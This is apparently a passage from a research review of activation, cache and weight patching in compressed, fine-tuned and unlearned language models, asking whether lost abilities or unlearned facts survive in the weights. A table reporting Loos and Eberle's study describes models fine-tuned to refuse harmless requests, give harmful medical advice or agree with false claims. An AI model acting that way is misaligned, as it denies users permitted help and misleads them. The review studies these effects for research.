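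All the experiments used one random seed. This matters more for the randomly pruned models, each of which came from a single draw. The main result is less affected because choosing neurons by weight size gives the same selection every time.

On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, removing 30% of the neurons by weight size cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads left it at 66.1%. MLP layers perform most of the computation in this task, so here the neurons were part of that computation.

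### Perplexity as a measure of damage

Developers usually judge a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that perplexity ranked versions of the same model well but understated the harm. In 33 of 34 pairs, the version with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on general-knowledge questions. But with the best settings, a rise of 6% to 16% in perplexity came with a 10% to 23% fall in accuracy. The lost facts were mostly obscure. In most of the models, rounding removed around half of the correct answers that no other model in the study gave, but fewer than a tenth of those that all the others gave. Ordinary text seldom depends on such obscure facts, so losing them barely raises perplexity.

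Different compression methods also tend to harm performance on the same texts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of methods that round weights to 3 or 4 bits and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on the same texts. This may be why perplexity ranks similar methods reliably.

Perplexity is less reliable for comparing different kinds of damage. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured a better (lower) perplexity for the model that preferred the wrong name (74.6) than for one that had lost 30% of its heads at random (140.1), although the second model did better on the names task (36.4% against 17.7%). The second model's perplexity comes from a single random draw, and one narrow task can't show which model was worse overall. But the first model's perplexity did not show that it had reversed its answers.

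### What the three designs can establish

Zhou and colleagues' cross-model patches show that most of a 4-bit model can still use a good vector. They are weaker evidence about what rounding did to the model, because the experiment had no noise control. Meng and colleagues had found the same sensitive position using random noise in an undamaged model, so the strong effect at that position may reflect how models recall facts in general. The case for early damage in Llama rests mainly on the experiments that changed the precision of particular layers.

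Sathyanarayanan and Xu's design can show whether a location is specific to one kind of damage. In two of the three models, the locations were mostly not specific. They also applied their steering to the original model, which let them distinguish a repair from a general improvement. Neither check shows how the heads combine to produce a wrong answer.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka knew what each head normally does, so they could distinguish a missing head from a working head with bad input. But they patched only between prompts within each model, not from the original model into the pruned one. Copying the original outputs of the steering heads into the model with 30% of its neurons missing would test the explanation directly. If the pruned model then predicted "Mary" again, that would show that the name movers still work, but not which of the roughly 11,000 missing neurons had mattered.

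## When fine-tuning weakens earlier abilities

Unlike rounding a model's weights, fine-tuning is meant to change the model's behavior. If the model then loses an older ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, training may have destroyed the weights behind that ability, or the weights may still work but be overridden by something newly learned. Benchmark scores fall in the same way in both cases.

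### Cross-model patching and entity tracking

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain an ability that fine-tuning had improved. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, in phrases such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Two copies fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes. One copy had all its weights trained, while the other used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that the model adds to them.

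A circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, found by path patching, matched the full model's accuracy on its own. The same heads scored 73% and 72% in two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, while random sets of 72 heads scored about 1%. The fine-tuned models' own circuits had 175 heads and included nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened and extended an existing mechanism.

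In the circuit, one group of heads passes on the position of the right object, and a final group attends to that position and copies the object to the output. Prakash and colleagues patched each group's outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Patching the final group raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models, and patching the position heads also helped substantially.

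The result for the final group is weaker evidence than it looks, because those heads' outputs encode the object itself. Patching them supplies "apple" no matter where in the model the improvement arose. The position heads mostly supply a location, which Llama-7B's own final heads still have to use, so the result for the position heads is better evidence that fine-tuning improved an earlier step. The experiment also showed that activations from a fine-tuned copy can work in the original model.

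### Corrupting a known circuit

Chhabra and colleagues used fine-tuning to damage an ability on purpose. They chose the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where the circuit was already known, and made three corrupted training sets of 6,360 sentences each. The table shows how each one changed the sentence "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca".

| Training set | Change | Result |
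|---|---|---|
| Name moving | The last word becomes a random name, such as "Stephanie" | After three passes through the data, the model barely prefers the right name |
| Subject duplication | The last word becomes "Mark" | After five passes, the logit difference falls from 3.55 to −11.06 |
| Duplication | The second "Mark" becomes a random name, such as "Tim" | No significant change in the mechanism |

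After training on the name-moving set, the model still completed a prompt about John and Mary with the right name, "Mary", so accuracy on this prompt would not have dropped. But the logit for "Mary" was 21.70 and the logit for "Elizabeth", who was not in the prompt, was 21.40, which made "Mary" only about 1.35 times as probable. The name mover heads had stopped copying the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered the name mover heads away from both names in the prompt.

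After the subject-duplication training, the name movers raised the score of the repeated name and lowered the score of the correct name. The negative name movers also reversed. Replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with averages no longer made a significant difference. This may be because a model can solve the new, easier task by copying the most recent name without checking which name appears twice. The logit difference of −11.06 shows that the model learned a different rule, but not whether it could still apply the old one.

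To locate the damage, Chhabra and colleagues patched each head's attention pattern, and separately its whole output, from the corrupted model into the original. The largest effects were mostly in heads of the original circuit, and they concluded that the corruption was localised there. But this noising experiment picks out heads that both changed and matter to the task. The original model does the task with the circuit's heads, so many kinds of damage would show up in them, much as random noise and rounding did in two of the three compressed models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested. Repeating the experiment with random changes to the weights would show whether the location is specific to this training.

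Patching the attention pattern of one newly involved head in layer 8 lowered performance, but patching the head's whole output raised performance. The output includes the effect of the attention pattern, so a researcher who patched only the pattern would have misjudged the head's overall effect.

Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on the uncorrupted sentences. Performance recovered, and the original heads returned to their original functions. The circuits in the two retrained models reproduced 95% and 96% of the full models' performance. A second task, choosing a year later than a given one, showed the same pattern of damage and recovery.

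The model's recovery after retraining has been described as neuroplasticity. It is only moderate evidence that the ability had survived, because the retraining data taught the task the model had lost. The same data raised an undamaged GPT-2 small's logit difference from 3.55 to 11.56 in three passes, so the model learns quickly from it. The return of the same heads in the same roles is more suggestive. Retraining a copy with those heads' weights reset would show how much of the recovery depended on what the corrupted model still contained.

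### How much of a circuit remains

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and the paper examines whether reinforcement learning also preserves more of a model's circuits.

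They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for a circuit in each version of the model. The search used pairs of chemistry questions that differed in, for example, the molecule or the letter marking the right answer. Each head $h$ received an adjustable number $m_h$ between 0 and 1, which set how much of its activation came from the donor question:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{recipient}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{donor}}$$

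Gradient descent adjusted these numbers to make the model give the answer expected after the swap, with a penalty for using many heads. The heads that ended up patched formed the circuit. The last column of the table shows how much a random set of heads of the same size would overlap with the original circuit.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Original circuit retained | Expected by chance |
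|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 51.6% | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 51.4% | 68% | 51% |

Because the original circuit contains half of all the heads, the overlap after supervised fine-tuning is only 6 percentage points above chance. Reinforcement learning retained clearly more, but its 68% overlap doesn't mean that training destroyed the other 32%, since a second search in the unchanged original model might also return a somewhat different set of heads. Repeating that search would give a fairer baseline than 100%.

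The word "retained" may also be misleading. According to the paper's description of its method, the reinforcement learning model started from the supervised one. If so, some heads must have dropped out of the circuit during supervised training and returned during reinforcement learning.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserving circuits may help explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Their experiment can't test this well because they found the circuit using chemistry questions, which are close to the new training task, while the abilities at risk were others, such as common sense, following instructions and writing code. A head may leave the chemistry circuit only because the model now answers chemistry questions differently. They report that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting but give no scores for the older abilities,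 so readers can't compare the size of the loss with the number of heads that changed.

Two of the paper's other results also count against the idea that fine-tuning simply breaks circuits. Each of the three circuits, including the smaller one left by supervised fine-tuning, fully reproduced its own model's performance on the chemistry task. Neither training method changed the most important heads more than the others (correlations of −0.125 and 0.022).

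A more direct test would start with a circuit for one of the forgotten abilities. Researchers could take the heads that dropped out of the circuit in the supervised model, restore their original outputs, and check whether the benchmark score rises more than when they restore the same number of other heads. They would also need to test more than one model. The study gives a reason not to rely on model outputs alone, since the reinforcement learning model kept more of the circuit than the supervised model did, but its output probabilities moved further from the original's.

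### Letting one model read and another write

When a language model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a standard transformer, later tokens can access earlier ones only through this cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the cache between a fine-tuned model and its original, so that one model in effect read the prompt and the other wrote the answer.

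They used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours, then patched the cache between the original and fine-tuned models in both directions. Putting the fine-tuned cache into the original model tests whether a change in how the prompt is processed is enough to produce the behaviour. Putting the original cache into the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on that change.

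| Behaviour added by training | Original model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Habits, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions, such as giving harmful advice or agreeing with false claims | Appears to a substantial degree if the patch covers the whole prompt or also the answer | Mostly disappears, though agreement with false claims often needs a larger patch |
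| Skills, such as extracting records or converting spelling to pronunciation | Mostly absent, though pronunciation partly transfers | Mostly remains if the patch covers only the prompt |

After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave seriously misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave such answers with its own cache, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far.

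Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time. For habits and dispositions, most of the change came when the patch reached a few tokens in the fixed text around the user's message, especially the last token before the answer. These tokens were identical in every training example, which may be why training could attach a general behaviour to them.

The models had gained all 12 behaviours during fine-tuning, so applying the results to lost skills takes some inference. The refusal task is the closest to a loss, because the original model answered these requests and the fine-tuned one declined them. With the original cache, the fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing, so it could evidently still respond. However, the experiment counted refusals and did not check whether the new responses were correct.

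If a new habit is hiding an old skill, patching in the original model's representations of the prompt may bring the skill back. If the skill depends on weights that the model uses while it writes, the same patch will probably fail, because the fine-tuned model still writes the answer. The skills in the experiment behaved this way. The original model extracted no records correctly when it wrote from the fine-tuned model's cache, even after fine-tuning at ten times the usual learning rate (the size of each training step).

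A failed patch still doesn't prove that the skill's weights are damaged, because a strongly trained habit can persist without its cache and might still hide an intact skill. In Qwen2.5, the habit of answering in German disappeared under the original cache at the usual learning rate, but appeared in 64% of answers at ten times that rate and 86% at twenty times. Refusal persisted in every answer at ten times the rate. Training all the weights had about the same effect on German as LoRA at eight times the learning rate.

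The cache can also carry skills in principle. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which caches optimised for reasoning tasks matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. Their negative result concerns only what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache, so a cache built to restore a lost skill might still work.

### Patching weights instead of activations

Patching a layer's activations can restore an answer even when that layer's weights are undamaged, as in the Colosseum example. *Weight Patching* describes copying one component's weights from one version of a model to another, while the rest of the model runs as usual on the same prompt.

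The paper studies instruction following, comparing original models $O$ with copies $T$ trained to follow instructions. The effect of copying component $c$ is

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(O^{c \leftarrow T}, x) - F(O, x)}{F(T, x) - F(O, x)}\right]$$

Here $O^{c \leftarrow T}$ is the original model with the trained weights for that component, and the average is over prompts $x$. The score $F$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer aligns with a direction associated with the instruction. The formula is the usual recovery formula, with the trained model as the intact one. For activation patching, the first term in the numerator becomes the score when the component's activation, rather than its weights, comes from $T$.

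When applied to Llama-3.2-3B on the task of answering in capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads in the trained model badly damaged the behaviour. Restoring those heads alone in the original model recovered little of it, while restoring the neurons recovered much more. According to the paper, the neurons' weights store much of what the model learned in training, and the heads gather and route the resulting signal.

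As further support, the paper traces back from the 20 top-ranked heads in each task to the neurons that supply them. Across six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, these neurons overlapped by an average of 35% with those found through weight patching. However, some of this overlap is expected because both lists depend on how training changed the neurons' weights.

To study a lost skill, a researcher could reverse the method and copy original weights into the weakened model. But the early neurons acted as a group, so removing a fairly small set made performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. If a loss works the same way, restoring one neuron's weights at a time could recover almost nothing, even if all the damage is in the neurons being restored.

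Computing time is another limit. Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 20 days on the paper's hardware, while an estimate from gradients took 28 seconds. The two methods agreed on only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, compared with 80% in the 3-billion-parameter one. The method also copies only the query and output weights of each attention head, because some models share key and value weights among several heads. It would therefore miss damage to the key and value weights.

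### When the visible change is not enough

When fine-tuning changes a representation that researchers already understand, that change is an obvious explanation for any gain or loss in performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested such an explanation in Llama-3.1-8B. The model correctly answered 36.3% of questions with gaps of up to 95 months, such as "What month is four months after June?"

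The model represents the numbers in these questions partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a position. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 71.9% and moved the representations closer to ideal circles. Todd and colleagues then trained another copy only to improve the circles, without scoring its answers, and its accuracy rose to 73.3%.

Patching the 16 directions in which the original and trained activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. Patching only the circle coordinates from either trained model into the original raised accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%, and patching the same number of random coordinates also had almost no effect. The circles were blurred in the original model and sharper after training, but this change seems to explain little of the improvement.

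A second task gave a similar result. The model had to break lines of text at a consistent width, and it missed that width by an average of 13.5 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error to 4.6 characters, and training only the representation of line length reduced it to 7.3. Patching that representation from either trained copy into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9.

The sharper circles could be a side effect of the useful changes, or they could help only in combination with them. A denoising patch can't distinguish these possibilities because it would recover little accuracy in either case, just as restoring one of two necessary heads recovers nothing. Removing the sharper circles from a trained model while leaving its other changes in place would be a useful further test. Patching the 16 directions works better, but those directions were chosen for how much they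 changed, so they may combine several effects, and the method doesn't provide an interpretation of them. If fine-tuning blurs a representation and accuracy falls, the blurring may likewise explain little of the fall by itself.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish facts a model can no longer retrieve from facts it has lost. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each attribute, such as home town, they split the possible answers in half and gave one half to each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

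Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. As training continued, recall partly returned, then slowly declined. The continued training did not include group A, so the recovery had to come from information the model still held. This is stronger evidence that the information survived than a recovery after retraining on the lost task would be.

Palit and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simpler network that stores facts by linking a vector for each subject to an answer. All the subject vectors share a common part, whose weight is $\alpha$. Early in fine-tuning, the internal vector $h_a$ for an old fact $a$ changes at approximately the rate

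$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. The right side is the same for every old fact, so all of them shift together towards the half of the answers that the new facts use.

Suppose the correct answer to an old fact is "Boston", with a logit of 10. "Denver", in the same half of the answers, has 6, and "Lima", in the other half, has 5. A shared shift that adds 8 to every answer in Lima's half makes the model output "Lima", but "Boston" still beats "Denver" by 4, and subtracting the shift restores the correct answer. If a further change specific to this fact lowers "Boston" to 5, "Denver" has the highest logit after the shift is subtracted, so the model has lost the information that favored "Boston" over "Denver".

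The network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to interfere with those facts too, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

In the transformer, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in logits over all of group A's facts about an attribute and subtracted that average from the logits for each fact. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. This subtraction supports a stronger conclusion than an ordinary patch from the original model, because that patch might contain the answer. The subtraction used the same numbers for everyone in the group, so it couldn't have added information about which person comes from Boston.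 The model must still have held that information.

Palit and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on facts it knew before fine-tuning. They trained it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones. When the new facts were about invented people, with answers assigned at random, the model's recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then declined. When the new facts matched real products to their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift stayed useful for the product facts because the kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer.

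For each weight matrix in the transformer layers, they then calculated the change made by fine-tuning and removed its strongest direction. This restored most of the forgotten facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the loss was therefore still reversible, even though training had failed to reverse it. The edit also weakened recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version remembered more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

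The experiments' design made this kind of recovery more likely, because the new answers came from a range that the old facts did not use. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned the small transformer on people whose answers came from both halves, the shared push largely cancelled out. Recall of both old groups declined slowly from the start, and there was no collapse for later training to reverse.

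## When a model has been trained to forget

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private details, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. Training a new model without the data would be the surest method, but it usually costs too much, so developers adjust the existing model. Some methods lower the probability of the old answers, others train the model to reply "I don't know", and others push its activations on the unwanted topic in a random direction.

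Unlearning suits the study of lost abilities because the loss is intended and the original model is still available for comparison. Researchers can sometimes add a third model that never learned the material. For example, TOFU, a common benchmark, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another on all but 20, then train the first copy to forget those 20.

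### Stored knowledge, or the route to it

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used patching to find out what unlearning changes. They gave the name "value vector" to the fixed vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, and "coefficient" to the activation that scales it.

Unlearning could remove an answer by changing the value vectors, the weights that store the knowledge. It could also change the coefficients or the outputs of the attention layers. To test these three hypotheses, Hong and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known subjects each, such as Harry Potter. They then restored one of the three parts from the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time.

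They scored recovery as $1 - E_{\text{patched}}/E_{\text{unlearned}}$, where $E$ is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. Restoring attention in one layer also changes the coefficients in later layers, so they ran a stricter version that held the other two parts at their unlearned values.

| Part restored | Recovery score | Recovery score, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
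| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 in LLaMA, 0.2 in OLMo |
| Coefficients | 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more in the last three layers |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | Peak above 0.9 | |

Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly by altering the coefficients in the last few layers. The models' answers to unrelated questions also got worse as unlearning went on, which fits a change to a part of the model used for many topics.

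Because the score uses squared differences, 0.8 means that the patch closed only about 55% of the distance to the original logits. The result for value vectors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if an answer needs both the right vectors and the right coefficients, restoring the vectors alone will recover nothing, even if unlearning has damaged them. The result for coefficients is better evidence, because the patched model used its own value vectors, and those in the last layers evidently still worked. But it doesn't test the value vectors in the middle layers, where models seem to do much of their factual recall.

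### How deep the forgetting goes

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) patches in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original. If unlearning has removed a fact from an activation, copying that activation into the original should make the right answer less likely. The paper calculates a depth score for each question in three steps.

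1. They copy the residual stream after one layer from the never-trained model into the original, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. They record the fall in the answer's log probability, $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$, and repeat this for every layer.
2. They do the same with the unlearned model as the donor, which gives $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$.
3. They keep the layers where the never-trained donor caused a fall of more than 0.05, and average the ratio of the two falls:

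$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}} \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{never}},\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}}}$$

The clip function keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations do at least as much harm as those of a model that never learned the fact, and 0 means they do no harm.

On a question whose answer was "historical fiction", the never-trained donor lowered the answer's log probability by 1.30 at layer 13 and the unlearned donor lowered it by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The score across all layers was 0.21, so the original model could still recover most of the answer. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.80, which would suggest that the fact was mostly gone. Lee and colleagues think unlearning had distorted the activations so that the original model's later layers could still decode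 them but the lens could not.

The researchers tested the depth score on 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, made with eight methods at various settings, and compared it with 19 other measures. They also used a separate set of 60 models, half of which had learned about the forgotten authors. Given a random model from each half, the depth score correctly identified the one that had learned about them 97.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 94.7% for the best measure based on outputs. The depth score was much more stable than that measure when the researchers rounded the models' weights to 4 bits or briefly retrained them (0.93 against 0.38, out of 1), though another output-based measure reached 0.88.

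The table ranks the eight methods by a combined score for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, first using only outputs and then adding depth to the privacy part.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Rank by outputs | Rank with depth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative answer | 1 | 1 | 0.816 |
| NPO | Make the old answer less likely than in the original | 2 | 3 | 0.619 |
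| SimNPO | Make the old answer less likely, without reference to the original | 3 | 2 | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the old answer | 4 | 4 | 0.686 |
| GradDiff | Predict the forgotten data badly and the rest well | 5 | 5 | 0.515 |
| RMU | Move activations in a random direction | 6 | 6 | 0.667 |
| UNDIAL | Imitate the original with the right token's score reduced | 7 | 7 | 0.871 |
| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" | 8 | 8 | 0.251 |

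Adding depth to the ranking only swaps NPO and SimNPO, but ranking by depth alone would put UNDIAL first. UNDIAL does badly overall because its outputs make it easy to tell that the model was once trained on the forgotten data. The swap also depends on how the settings are chosen. The table uses the settings that scored best on outputs alone. When Lee and colleagues included depth in the choice, NPO's depth rose by 0.199 to about 0.82, above SimNPO's in the table.

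Depth also varies between questions. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no questions had an average depth of 0.62, while every other type averaged below 0.05. For most facts, that model had learned to say "I don't know" with little change to its activations.

### When the recipient already knows the fact

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) objects to a common interpretation of successful patches, that the restored activation contained the recalled fact. In causal tracing, the recipient is a model that can already recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle. If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, the later layers may have supplied the city.

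In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M the capitals of invented countries in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly. When they added a single direction to the activation just before the answer, it completed the second prompt correctly 92% of the time. A direction derived from facts about birth years worked almost as well (91%). That direction could not have contained the capitals, so they must have come from the model itself.

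To rule this out, Kim and colleagues patched into a model that had never learned the facts. The donor was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors, and the recipient was a copy fine-tuned without 5% of them. Both models received a question about a missing author and the start of the correct answer, then predicted the next token. The recipient got 61% of these tokens right by itself, presumably because many were common words or easy to guess. Copying in the donor's residual stream at the last position raised this to 100%, so the missing information must have come from the donor.

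A patch after the last layer is bound to succeed, so it is more informative to know how early the patch starts to work. For each token that the recipient could not predict unaided, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer from which the patch succeeded at every later layer:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : \text{patching after layer } k \text{ gives the right token for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

They call this layer the formation–readout boundary. The donor is still forming the answer up to that point, and the remaining layers only have to read it out, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well. The boundary varied widely from token to token.

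Patching the last position shows the layer at which the answer becomes available there, which may be well after the model has retrieved the fact. For example, a model could retrieve an author's birthplace at the author's name in layer 10 and move it to the last position in layer 20. Patching the last position at layer 15 would then fail, even though the donor had already retrieved the birthplace.

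Kim and colleagues used this result to design an unlearning method that estimates the boundary for each token and removes the answer there. They tested statistically whether the unlearned model differs from the never-trained one, with a higher p-value meaning a closer match. On the same benchmark, their method averaged 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the next best. After 4-bit rounding, its score fell to 0.30. Some of the knowledge may have survived and reappeared, or rounding may have changed the model's answers in other ways.

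The depth of the computation may also affect how hard a fact is to unlearn. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that hard-to-unlearn examples relied on circuits with longer pathways through later layers of the original model. When they used these circuits to choose a harder set of TOFU questions, unlearning was 14.1 points less effective on average. They found the circuits with gradient-based estimates, which can be inaccurate on factual recall, but the questions they chose were still harder to unlearn.

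### Three conclusions from a successful patch

A patch that brings back a forgotten answer might support any of three conclusions:

- **The knowledge remains.** The unlearned model's weights still contain the fact.
- **The unlearned model can use a supplied state.** Its later layers can turn a good activation into the right answer.
- **The donor supplied the answer.** The activation contained everything that a model without the fact would need.

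When a patch from the original model works, it shows that the unlearned model can use the patched-in state. But if that state already contained the answer, the patch is not evidence that the unlearned model still has the knowledge, because the same patch would have worked on a model that had completely erased the fact.

This weakens Hong and colleagues' conclusion. Their best results came from the last two or three of 32 layers, where the original model has probably finished forming most of its answers, so the donor may have supplied those answers. The patches show that the last layers can still express knowledge of Harry Potter, but not that the rest of the model has kept it. A never-trained control would be hard to make because both models learned these subjects in pretraining.

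The problem is more visible in a study of image classifiers by Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*. They tested 12 ways of making a classifier forget one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into more interpretable features, to find the features specific to that class. They then moved the unlearned model's features towards the original's, and past them:

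$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{unl}} + 10\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}})$$

With a multiplier of 1, this would be an ordinary patch of those features. For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on birds rose above 80% in at least one of the three layers tested, and the study concluded that most methods only suppress what they are meant to delete. But one of the eight methods was to retrain the pretrained model without any pictures from the bird class, and that model's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to as much as 99.6%.

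The study attributes this to general features of birds learned in pretraining, which is plausible, but the donor could also have supplied the class, especially with the difference multiplied by ten. Either way, the test can't distinguish a classifier that has suppressed what it learned in fine-tuning from one that never learned it there. Failed restorations are ambiguous too. The only method that stayed at 0% throughout resets some of the model's layers, and if those layers come after the patch, they may be unable to use the restored features.

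The objection applies less to the depth score, although the recipient is the original model, which contains every fact. Lee and colleagues patch only the positions that predict the answer, so the recipient can still retrieve information about the author at earlier positions. They measure how much of the answer it can supply this way by patching from a never-trained donor. If an activation from the unlearned model does less harm than one from the never-trained donor at the same layer, it must contain something useful that the other lacks. This could be the fact itself or only a cue that helps the recipient retrieve it.

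The unlearned model's activations might also fit the original better simply because it started from the original's weights, which would make forgetting look shallower than it is, but this effect seems small. At the smallest model size tested, models trained separately without 10% and 50% of the forgotten material scored 0.15 and 0.50, close to what would be expected from the missing material alone.

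A more direct test would patch the same activation from the original model into both the unlearned model and the never-trained one. Suppose a patch at layer 12 restores 70% of the answers in the unlearned model and 20% in the never-trained one. The extra 50 points would have to come from something the unlearned model still has. Patching the unlearned model's activations into the never-trained model would test whether the unlearned model's earlier layers still form the answer.

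### Recovering facts without supplying them

Other studies avoid the problem by trying to recover forgotten facts without using a donor that contains them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) made a model forget one set of authors and calculated how this shifted its activations. Using that shift to steer a model that had unlearned a different set brought back facts about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten.

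Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a decoder on each layer's activations, using 80% of the forgotten questions, and tested it on the rest. The decoders often recovered answers that the model no longer gave. For example, an unlearned model answered "2004" to a question about the year of a party, while the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. A decoder might also learn to guess typical answers, so its results need to be compared with those of decoders trained on a model that never learned the facts. That comparison also has to allow for guessing, because *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model never trained on TOFU's forgotten authors still answered a considerable share of the questions about them correctly.

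Retraining a model can reveal knowledge that does not show in its outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a model trained only on English. The two behaved almost identically, but when both were then trained on Korean, the model that had already been trained on it learned much faster.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that learning one set should not teach the other. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat.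 With four options per question, if the original scored 70%, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is 81% of the original's margin over the 25% expected from chance. Even so, most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, because neither the retraining data nor a donor could have supplied it.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning removes facts more thoroughly when a model has learned them in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Models learn the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors in fine-tuning, so tests on TOFU may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for the knowledge developers most want to remove.

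## Tests of the method: compensation, misleading directions and known circuits

Researchers usually judge a component's importance by whether patching it changes the model's output, but this inference can be wrong. Later components may compensate for one that a researcher has removed, which makes it look unimportant. A patch may also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, which makes the patched component look more important than it is.

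### Later layers that make up for a loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. They calculated how much the layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and they measured how far that logit fell when they replaced the output with the layer's output on other prompts. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacing the output also deprives later layers of information. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the fall was usually smaller.

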